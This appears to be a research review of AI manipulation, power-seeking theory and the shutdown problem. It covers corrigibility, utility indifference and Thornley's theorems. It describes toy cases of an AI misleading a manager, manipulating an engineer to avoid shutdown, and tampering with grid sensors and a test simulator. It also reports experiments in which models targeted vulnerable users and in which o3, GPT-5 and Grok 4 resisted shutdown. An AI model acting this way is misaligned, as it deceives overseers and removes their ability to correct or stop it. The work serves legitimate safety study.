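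A large field experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), provides evidence about the first link. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of the social network X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It did not measurably change which party they identified with. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. One likely reason is that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they continue to follow after it is switched off.

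So a real feed can change opinions, and the change can outlast the feed. But the experiment doesn't show that people used X more *because* their opinions had changed, which the second link requires, let alone that the algorithm chose posts for their effect on opinions. The change may be a side effect of showing people whatever holds their attention.

### From incentive to manipulation

Carroll and colleagues list several reasons why a system might not act on an incentive to manipulate people. It may have had too little data or training to learn that influencing people helps it meet its objective, it may be incapable of doing so, or it may have settled on another strategy that is good enough. It may also plan over too short a period, since no recommender can get a user addicted with a single post. Manipulation can also occur without any incentive. A language model trained to imitate human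 writing will pick up manipulative phrases from novels and online arguments, whether or not using them helps it achieve anything.

This is one reason why Carroll and colleagues consider intent, covertness and harm alongside incentives. Without intent, even accidents would count as manipulation.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose that, roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have expected at least as much utility from a different action, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If an honest report were certain to win approval, it would be worth 100 to the AI, which is more than the 90 it expects from misleading the manager. So by this test, the AI misled her in order to win approval. It did not intend to risk detection, because guaranteeing detection would not make honesty any more attractive. Ward and colleagues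 proved that an agent can intend to cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, which is also the condition for an instrumental control incentive.

The two ideas still differ. In one example, a recommender has accurate information about whether a user prefers comedy or drama, and the user will watch anything that is either in his preferred genre or addictive. Helpful and addictive recommendations both keep him watching every time, so a maximiser is indifferent between them. This safety is fragile, because addictive content would score higher if the recommender got his taste wrong even occasionally.

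Researchers can apply a version of the test from outside, by fixing an outcome and watching whether the system's behaviour changes. When a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, it told him to call an ambulance. When he added that one was already on its way, it advised him to take the aspirin, which suggests that it had been trying to get him help. But the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him how. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

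*Instrumental Choices* (2026) uses a related comparison to study AI agents. An agent is allowed to take the same action in two versions of a task, but the action helps with the task in only one. If the agent takes the action more often when it helps, the action's usefulness must be part of the reason, since the permission is the same in both versions.

Intent isn't enough to make influence manipulative either, because some systems influence people on purpose and nobody minds. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more. It would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe. The students know what it is for and have presumably agreed to it, so the influence isn't covert. Covertness is hard to measure, though. People may know that an algorithm picks the posts they see without knowing what it optimises,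 and it isn't clear how much they must be unaware of for its influence to count as covert. Asking them directly whether a system has influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

Judging harm requires comparing how a person changed with how she would have changed anyway. A social media feed could be compared with a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no social media at all, and each comparison may give a different answer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by separating the harm done by the process of manipulation from the harm done by its outcome. It argues that the process always does some harm, because it undermines a person's ability to reason for herself, while the outcome may or may not be bad for her. On this view, the AI wrongs its manager by manipulating her even if the plan turns out to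 be excellent.

Experiments suggest that language models often learn to manipulate people when training rewards it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. We would expect this pattern from the manager example. An AI that could estimate d for each of a hundred managers would mislead those with d below 0.24 and be honest with the rest, and an inspector who sampled a few of its reports might well see only honest ones.

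Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the hidden goal of changing people's minds about a public policy. They did not tell it to manipulate people, and they told it not to deceive them. About 8.8% of its responses contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 30.3% when they told it to use such cues. They did not measure how often the cues appear when the model has no goal, so it is unclear how much of the 8.8% is due to the goal.

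Their study of 10,101 participants across three subjects also measured whether the cues worked. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than written information cards did, but the version told to manipulate did no better than the other. On health, where people chose between two food supplements, the version told to manipulate persuaded more people to switch sides than the other did. In the manager example, this would mean that an honest report sometimes wins approval as often as a misleading one, in which case even a small chance of detection makes honesty the better choice.

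## How many goals give a maximiser reason to seek control

An AI that wants approval for its plan has a reason to influence the manager who could veto it. If only a few unusual goals gave an AI this kind of reason, developers could try to avoid them. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, such goals are common, because some things are useful for achieving almost any goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. Omohundro argued along these lines in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known form in 2012. He listed five such things: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

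Control over its principals, the people it answers to, would help an AI pursue many kinds of goal. They can shut it down, retrain it to have different goals, refuse it an upgrade or cut its computing budget. An AI that could make those decisions itself would be better able to achieve its goal, whether that was curing diseases or counting grains of sand.

Even if control would be useful to an AI, the AI wouldn't necessarily try to gain it. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that the instrumental convergence thesis moves from the claim that something would be useful to *have* to the claim that it would be rational to *pursue*. Most people would find a billion dollars useful, but few try to make it, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by acquiring resources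 first.

### Two rooms and a shutdown state

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the thesis for a simple kind of world, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function, which takes the place of utility, sets the reward for each state.

In the paper's main example, the agent has three options. It can enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave. It can enter a room on the left with two positions, L1 and L2, where it can stay in L1 or alternate between the two, but can't stay in L2. Or it can enter a room on the right, where it can stay in either R1 or R2. Once it enters either room, it can't leave.

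If a reward function makes going left the best choice, swapping the rewards in the left room with those in the right makes going right the best choice, because the agent can do there everything it could do on the left. So every reward function that favours left has a partner that favours right. The reverse doesn't always hold. If R2 is worth 10, L1 is worth 6 and everything else is worth 0, the agent goes right and averages 10. After the swap, L2 is worth 10 and R1 is worth 6. Alternating on the left averages only 5, so the agent still goes right.

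A similar argument applies to shutdown. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will choose the shutdown state only if that state is worth at least as much as each of L1, R1 and R2, since it could stay in any of those instead. If each state is equally likely to be worth the most, it will choose shutdown at most a quarter of the time. In a game like Pac-Man, where the player can reach thousands of other situations by staying alive, the fraction is tiny.

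Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward the agent gets by acting optimally from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. The fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, shutdown has power 1/2, L1 has 7/12 and R1 has 2/3, which is the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

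However, an action that leads to more power isn't always the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. This can happen when a slow route keeps three destinations open and a short cut leads to two of them. The slow route is better only if the best destination is the one the short cut doesn't reach.

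The theorems cover agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the tendency to seek power also appears in many cruder decision procedures, so long as changing the goal can redirect the agent's choice. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

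Counting states also raises a problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then perhaps make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland, but a sophisticated agent would more plausibly see that the states there are all much alike and value them alike. In that case, the number of states also tells us little about whether the agent would avoid shutdown.

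### Random desires without counting states

Gallow instead imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. No possible world is more likely than another to please her, and how much she likes one is independent of how much she likes the rest. In any single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. For example, she is as likely to prefer shutting down as staying on.

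With three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. If her desire for each world follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has standard deviation

σ × √(Σ p²)

where p is the probability the act gives to each world. For an act that is certain to produce one particular world, this is σ. For an act that spreads its probability equally over four worlds, it is σ/2, because likes and dislikes partly cancel. The more variable an act's expected utility, the better its chance of being the highest of three or more, and also of being the lowest. But this bias doesn't favour survival. If Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, keeping her running may leave *more* to chance than ending her.

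When Sia makes choices in several stages, Gallow finds two more biases, towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. The first matters for principals because retraining an AI changes what it wants. But a bias here means only that Sia is more likely to choose an act than she would be by chance. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. Disempowering people might even reduce Sia's choices, because she would have fewer agents to interact with.

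In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original thesis by comparing the lotteries an agent could bring about from different positions. If an agent in position A could bring about every lottery available in position B and some others, then an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose A than B, because it can never do worse there. This argument doesn't depend on how anyone divides the world into states, so Dreamland doesn't undermine it. If A extends the available lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, then every agent that cares about anything will prefer A and will take at least a small risk to get it. Survival usually counts as more power in this sense, because an AI that is still running could always do nothing and get what it would have got by shutting down.

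Gallow finds no advantage in staying on because he allows Sia to care about her own choices as well as their outcomes. She might, for example, dislike interrupting her calculation of the digits of π to take over the world. Tarsney's agents, by contrast, care only about final outcomes. The case for convergence is therefore stronger for an AI with a consequentialist objective, and that kind of objective also gives an AI a reason to manipulate people.

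Even for such an AI, Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. For example, suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/4 rather than 1/9. Ranking the two positions by power therefore wouldn't help someone who doesn't know the agent's goal predict which one it will choose.

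The exception is near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be very well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they were. So Tarsney thinks the thesis is most useful for predicting the behaviour of AI that has a good chance of gaining that much power, and much less useful in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals and pursuing power is risky.

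### Goals that fit the training

Developers train an AI until it behaves well, so its goal isn't random, but training may not remove every goal that would make it resist control. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examined how far training narrows the possibilities by considering all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, a video game where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, these include "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ran past it to the end.

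A trained agent may face a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where it can't reach any state it visited in training. Suppose it has learned a reward function that makes shutting down optimal. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly, the new function fits the training just as well, because training involved neither state. But the agent now prefers to carry on, since it can collect the larger reward repeatedly. With n such states to swap, each reward function that favours shutdown has n variants that oppose it. The share of reward functions fitting the training that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is therefore at least n/(n + 1), which is 90% for nine such states.

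Several assumptions favour this result. The agent must give future rewards enough weight for repeated visits to the same state to matter. It collects the reward for shutdown only once, and no reward is negative, so staying on never incurs a penalty. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that fit its training, which is one of the assumptions they would like others to relax.

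*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that this last assumption is implausible. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or leave it alone. Most of these options are bad, but the person is unlikely to choose a bad one because they have already learned about theft and cruelty. Modern AI systems also learn general features of situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to honour requests to stop may well honour a new request.

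This seems right as an objection to the figure of n/(n + 1). But it doesn't show that a system will learn the features its developers intended. The CoinRun agent also learned a general feature, and it was the wrong one. Thorstad accepts that giving AI more practice with shutdown requests during training might help, but argues that the theorem provides no evidence that current training leaves a dangerous gap.

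### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a highly capable AI about what she wants before it could safely maximise a fixed objective. They don't assume that goals are random.

They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network knows nothing about its surroundings or its designer's wishes, and it will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that expertly pursues an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes could rearrange the world into something terrible. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value to the designer is below a threshold t, set somewhere between these two levels. To stay above t, the objective must contain at least this many bits of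 information about what the designer wants:

(1/p) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

Here b is the value of expertly pursuing an unrelated objective, plus a margin for its variability. p is the highest probability, averaged over the environments the AI might face, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The expression in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because the designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so she has to describe a long list of acceptable alternatives.

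With t = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p at one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 0.3 gigabytes. Language models learn from much more text than that, although only some of it reveals what people want. Meeting the requirement becomes hopeless if, as Marklund and colleagues suggest for an AI that maintains a company's software, describing a single outcome takes terabytes and there are millions or billions of alternatives.

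The calculation assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes form groups with the same value, but learning one group's value still reveals nothing about another's. Thorstad's snake is a problem for both versions, because if a few broad lessons about harm apply to billions of outcomes, the designer may need far less information. The result also concerns an AI that actively maximises a fixed objective, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most current systems, which stop learning before release, don't explicitly do this.

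They also prove that limiting an AI's capability by the right amount can produce good results. Suppose the AI chooses a probability distribution P over its possible policies to maximise

λ × (expected score on the objective) − (distance of P from P₀)

where P₀ is a harmless but uninformed way of behaving and λ sets how hard the AI optimises. However little information the designer can provide, there is some objective and some value of λ above zero for which the AI does better than P₀, provided that the policies in P₀ are not always equally good. A gentle push towards a roughly correct objective improves on P₀, whereas a hard push finds the objective's mistakes. The proof doesn't tell designers which objective or which λ to use, and "better" may mean only slightly better than a robot lying on the floor.

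### When manipulation is the cheapest route

At most, these theorems show that many goals give an AI a reason to keep its options open, which it could do without manipulating anyone. It could do such good work that nobody wants to stop it, argue its case honestly, or tamper directly with the systems people use to control it. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI that manages an electricity grid and must reduce outages. Many outages happen because safety sensors shut down part of the grid, so the AI loosens the sensors' limits. Then it alters the simulator that tests its code. If it can make these changes without help, it gains nothing by deceiving the engineers.

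Suppose the company then locks the simulator so that only one engineer can change it. Technical interference becomes harder, so misleading that engineer becomes more attractive by comparison. The AI already writes to her as part of its job, so the only downside of trying may be the risk that she notices. Manipulation is most likely to be the easiest way to gain control when a few people hold a lot of authority, depend on the AI for their information and would refuse an honest request.

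Adding reviewers can make it riskier to leave something out of a report. If three people check the report independently and each has a one in ten chance of spotting the omission, there is about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one of them will. That would be enough to make honesty the better choice for the AI that wanted its manager's approval. The protection is weaker if all three rely on the same summary, because one well-chosen omission may then fool them all.

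Manipulation is also pointless when people would agree anyway. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has taken power from the others. A principal and an AI compete for control only if they want different things and the principal won't defer.

A maximiser and its owner are most likely to compete over retraining and shutdown. An AI can still pursue its goal by other means after most other decisions that go against it, but after retraining it may no longer have that goal. How much this matters depends on how far into the future the goal extends. An AI that only has to deliver a quart of milk by noon loses nothing if its owner retrains it that evening.

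## Why a maximiser interferes with its own off-switch

Shutting an AI down is the bluntest way to correct it, and the case is simple enough to model exactly. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagined an expected utility maximiser with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function that would give it no reason to interfere with the button or with the people who press it. They did not expect anyone to fit an advanced AI with a literal button. They wanted a small model of a broader property, which they called corrigibility. A corrigible agent meets at least four conditions:

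1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Most utility functions give an agent some reason to break the second condition, since programmers who know its real goal may change that goal. Penalising manipulation, the obvious remedy, gives the agent a reason to search for methods that the penalty doesn't cover, as in the manager's case. Soares and colleagues think nobody should build a system that runs such a search, even if its builders expect the search to fail. They say a toaster that burns bread shouldn't be fixed by adding a refrigerating element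 that competes with the heating coil.

### Setting the payoff for shutdown

In this model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent's utility function is T, which scores its ordinary task, if nobody presses the button, and S if somebody does. In the simplest version, S gives a fixed payoff c for shutting down and a lower one for anything else.

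The difficulty is choosing c. Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 to an AI, and that its engineer is as likely to press the button as not. If the AI leaves her alone, its expected utility is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c

It could instead talk her out of pressing. This would cut the chance of a press to 0.1, but the effort would lower the value of carrying on to 9. Its expected utility would then be

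0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c

which is higher than 5 + 0.5c whenever c is below 7.75. Or it could alarm her, at the same cost, and raise the chance of a press to 0.9. That gives 0.9 + 0.9c, which beats leaving her alone whenever c is above 10.25.

So the AI leaves the engineer alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If it gives up a tenth as much utility to influence her, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. If it gives up none, c must be exactly 10. The more persuasive the AI is, the more precisely c must be set. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that if an agent can give up utility to make a press less likely, some payoff is low enough to make this worthwhile, and if it can do so to make a press more likely, some payoff is high enough.

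Setting c too high can be dangerous. An agent that wants to shut down but can't reach the button might do something harmful to make people press it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building such agents in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, and think this problem is not so serious. If one escaped its developers' control, it would turn itself off, which would also warn them that it could escape. But to get any work out of it, the developers would presumably have to keep the button out of its reach until the work was done, and during that time it would have a reason to provoke them into pressing it.

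A fixed payoff for being switched off also stops working when the AI's prospects change. If carrying on becomes worth 20, a payoff of 10 gives the AI a reason to prevent people from pressing the off-switch. If carrying on becomes worth less than 10, the AI has a reason to get the switch pressed.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a payoff that adjusts itself. His technique, utility indifference, adds a correction term to S. For each first action a that the agent might take, the term is

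f(a) = E(T | no press, a) − E(S | press, a)

The first part compensates the agent for everything it would have expected from carrying on. The second takes away what it expects to get from S. If the programmers press the button, the agent's expected utility is therefore

E(S | press, a) + f(a) = E(T | no press, a)

which is exactly what it expects if they don't. Since the two cases are worth the same, the chance of a press drops out, and the agent simply picks the first action with the highest E(T | no press, a).

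In the engineer's case, leaving her alone is now worth 10 whether or not she presses the button, and both talking her out of it and alarming her are worth 9. The AI therefore leaves her alone, and would do so however little utility it would lose by influencing her. It works on its task unless she presses the button, in which case it shuts down, because the correction depends only on its first action and can't affect its choice of the second. No fixed payoff could produce all of this behaviour as circumstances changed.

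But the agent now acts like an ordinary maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button. A driver who was certain she would never need to brake wouldn't pay for brakes. Similarly, an AI that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. This breaks the fourth condition for corrigibility. Machines that can't stop lower the value of S, but the correction term f(a) rises by the same amount, so the agent doesn't register the loss.

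The agent also has a strange reason to control when the button is pressed. Suppose that T is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails. Then the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E(T | no press) is 10, and the agent builds the arm even though it doesn't make heads more likely. An agent that couldn't build an arm might do something destructive whenever it got bad news, so that people would press the button.

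The reverse case gives the AI a reason to manipulate its operator. If the operator presses the button whenever the coin lands heads, then no press means the coin landed tails, so E(T | no press) is 0. If the AI could persuade her to ignore the coin, that figure would rise to 5. The programmers want a button because they don't fully trust T, so the results the AI rates most highly may well be the ones that alarm them. Soares and colleagues conclude that the AI would then have an incentive to modify the programmers so that those results no longer alarmed them.

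They suggest a different kind of conditional might help. The agent could ask what would happen if something outside its control settled whether anyone pressed the button, instead of what is likely *given* that nobody pressed it. The coin would then be as likely to land heads as before, so the agent would gain nothing from the arm or the persuasion. Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, takes this approach. It scores each plan in two imagined worlds, one in which people ask for shutdown and one in which they don't, and ignores the plan's effect on which one is real. Because the shutdown world counts towards the score, the AI also has a reason to make its machinery stoppable.

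### An operator who fails to ask

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, showed that both kinds of indifference can still lead to manipulation. They describe three things that keep a person in control of shutdown:

- The AI is obedient, meaning that it shuts down whenever she asks.
- She is vigilant, meaning that she asks whenever, on the information she has, she can expect shutdown to be better for her.
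- The AI is cautious, meaning that on average shutting it down leaves her no worse off than a neutral level of 0. Without this condition, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

If an AI is obedient and cautious and ensures that its operator stays vigilant, its expected value to her is provably at least 0. In a counterexample concerning vigilance, an AI first decides whether to manipulate its operator, and later whether to shut down. She is equally likely to prefer that it shut down or carry on. If the AI doesn't manipulate her, she asks for shutdown exactly when she prefers it. If it does, she may fail to ask even though shutdown would be better for her. The AI's ordinary reward is somewhat higher if it manipulates her.

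An AI with utility indifference chooses the first action that maximises its expected reward if the human doesn't ask for shutdown. Manipulating her gives a higher expected reward in that case, so the AI manipulates her and then does whatever she asks. When she would prefer shutdown but the manipulation stops her from asking, the AI carries on and her utility is −4. Her expected utility over all the cases is −1/4, which is worse than if the AI had simply shut down. Causal indifference leads to the same choice.

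Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot that tries to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Suppose that flattery makes conversations longer, and also makes people less likely to end the ones they would be better off ending. A chatbot with either kind of indifference gains nothing from the second effect, but it still flatters people because of the first. Indifference removes the motive to manipulate people into changing what they ask for, but it doesn't make the AI avoid changing their requests as a side effect. Carey and Everitt could prove that indifference keeps people in control only by assuming that an AI with no interest in changing a person's request will leave that person vigilant, which the flattering chatbot doesn't do.

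One proposal is to require obedience, vigilance and caution directly, and let the AI maximise its reward only within those limits. Its proponents admit that checking for vigilance and caution requires knowing what is really good for the person, and a designer who knew that could tell the AI to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. An AI that met all three conditions could still manipulate people about things other than shutdown. For instance, it might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. She would have no reason to ask for shutdown, because on balance the AI would be doing her good.

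### Thornley's theorems

Someone might blame these failures on particular utility functions and hope for a better one. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, therefore started from conditions on an agent's preferences, most of them weaker than the axioms of expected utility. His agent has three choices. If it leaves the button alone, people press it with some probability g. If it tries to prevent a press, the probability is lower, and if it tries to cause one, the probability is higher. The choice affects nothing else. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

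- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges its present choices by what it expects to do next.
- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what else happens.
- If it likes two prospects equally, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive.
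- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a correspondingly lower chance of the second.

His First Theorem states that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the future in which the button stays unpressed, and to cause a press if it prefers the future in which someone presses the button. In outline, the proof is that the agent doesn't care about interference in itself, so its three choices differ only in the odds they give to the same two futures. By the last assumption, it picks the choice with the best odds of the future it prefers.

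An agent that satisfies the assumptions therefore has a reason to leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two futures. The Second Theorem is about how often an agent lacks such a preference when its preferences are also complete. Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It might discover from 0 to 5 facts before shutdown, whether shutdown comes early or late. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the time of shutdown is the same. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. With complete preferences, a lack of preference means exact indifference, so each early outcome can tie with at most one late outcome. In at least 30 of the pairs, then, the agent prefers one outcome to the other.

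If a maximiser is indifferent between three facts with an early shutdown and three facts with a late one, the prospect of a fourth fact before the late shutdown gives it a reason to resist the early one. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, compares this indifference to a knife edge, because the two futures must be exactly equally good. Similarly, an AI that could influence its engineer without giving anything up is indifferent only when the payoff is exactly 10.

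The argument so far has assumed that interfering with the button uses no resources. In practice it takes time and computing power, and an agent might leave the button alone to save them. But Thornley's Third Theorem implies that a patient agent may be willing to give up a lot to interfere. Suppose that the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, as any reasonably patient agent should. Suppose also that, once it has discovered 50 facts today, it doesn't care whether it shuts down tomorrow or spends tomorrow discovering nothing and shuts down the day after. It would then give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow and discover 101 facts instead. More patient agents would give up more. Developers can't easily avoid this by making agents impatient, because an agent that won't give up anything now for a larger gain later isn't much use.

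The theorems also imply that an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their assumptions. Utility indifference violates the first, because the correction term changes to keep the two futures equal. It also has the problems that Soares and colleagues found. Thornley's own proposal, POST, gives up completeness. Thorstad's objection concerns the assumption that the agent doesn't care about interference.

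### What a request to shut down tells the AI

Thorstad argues that the First Theorem leaves out the important fact that a person usually asks before pressing the button. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog prefers to eat it, but once Thorstad asks him to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. An agent's preferences before a request may be a poor guide to its preferences afterwards.

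*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It requires that blocking shutdown always be a worse option for the AI when it should shut down, and that causing shutdown always be a worse option when it shouldn't.

Thorstad thinks that a request changes two things. One is what the AI believes. People seldom interrupt a useful system for no reason, so a request to stop is evidence that carrying on is dangerous. Suppose that an AI expects to do 100 units of good by carrying on, but thinks there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe worth −5,000. Shutting down is worth 0. The expected utility of carrying on is

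0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 49

so it prefers to carry on. Then its engineer, sounding worried, asks it to stop. If this raises its estimate of the risk to 5%, the expected utility of carrying on falls to

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 5,000 = −155

and it prefers to shut down. It can do this while satisfying all six of Thornley's assumptions. Given what it now believes, the theorem even implies that it would help to bring the shutdown about.

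The argument works only if the outcome that worries the engineer is also bad according to the AI's utility function. An AI that cares only about making paperclips learns from her shutdown request that she is unhappy, but not that continuing would produce fewer paperclips. The AI must also not be certain that it understands the risks better than she does. The off-switch game, a model in which an AI is unsure what its principal wants, builds on both conditions.

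The other change is that the AI can value respect for people's wishes. If it does, it won't be indifferent between resisting a request and complying with it, even if everything afterwards is the same. This directly violates Thornley's third assumption, whether or not the AI thinks the request is wise.

Thorstad's model is limited as an account of manipulation because the person decides whether to make a request *before* the AI decides whether to interfere. An AI that had already shaped her opinions might never receive a request, and then it would not get the evidence a request provides or have to decide whether to respect her wishes. Leaving a bad test result out of a report, for example, could influence her before she decides whether to make a request. An AI that valued her honest judgement would have a reason not to mislead her, but that reason has to come from its goals, because she has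 not yet made a request.

### Whether training can produce a reliable aversion

The theorems would not apply to an AI that was strongly averse to resisting shutdown. Developers could try to train in this aversion, but Thornley doubts that they could rely on it. It would need to cover every method of resistance, including methods nobody thought of during training. It would also need to outweigh even an unusually large gain from staying on, and the Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent would sacrifice a lot to stay on. He argues that nobody yet understands these systems well enough to check whether the aversion meets either requirement.

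Thornley also argues that an aversion to resisting shutdown is hard to teach, because what counts as resisting depends on complicated human preferences. An AI that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying her is not. In both cases she doesn't press the button and may be equally pleased, so the AI would have to learn where good service ends and manipulation begins. Thornley thinks that simpler conditions, such as transitivity, are much easier to train into an agent, and he designed POST with this in mind.

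Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this aversion only if the AI were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who begged it to stop. Thornley's case that developers will struggle to make AI do *everything* people want doesn't show that it will be so indifferent to them. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always obey him but wouldn't kill him.

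This is a fair reply to someone who takes the theorems as proof that AI will resist shutdown in an emergency. But Thorstad limits his argument to existential catastrophes, and explicitly leaves aside the requirement that AI not manipulate or deceive its programmers. Less dramatic cases are likely to be more common, such as a company wanting to shut down an AI because a competitor's product is cheaper. The shutdown request would then be weak evidence of danger, and an AI with a general concern for people might sincerely conclude that they would be better off if it kept working.

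Training is also least likely to correct resistance that works by misleading people. Engineers can penalise an AI for disabling its off-switch because they can see that the switch no longer works. If the AI uses a misleading argument to talk them out of pressing the switch, and they never discover the flaw, they have no reason to penalise it and may even reward it for being helpful.

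## What current AI systems do when people can correct or stop them

A maximiser with an unfinished task has a reason to keep people from switching it off. Researchers test whether real systems act on this reason by giving a language model a task, interrupting it, and recording what it does.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, which Thorstad describes. They asked 13 leading models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they warned each model that using the command again would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

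Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its work, and its rate fell to 2% only when the researchers put shutdown above any other instruction. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, most models resisted more when the shutdown instruction was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd, because the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

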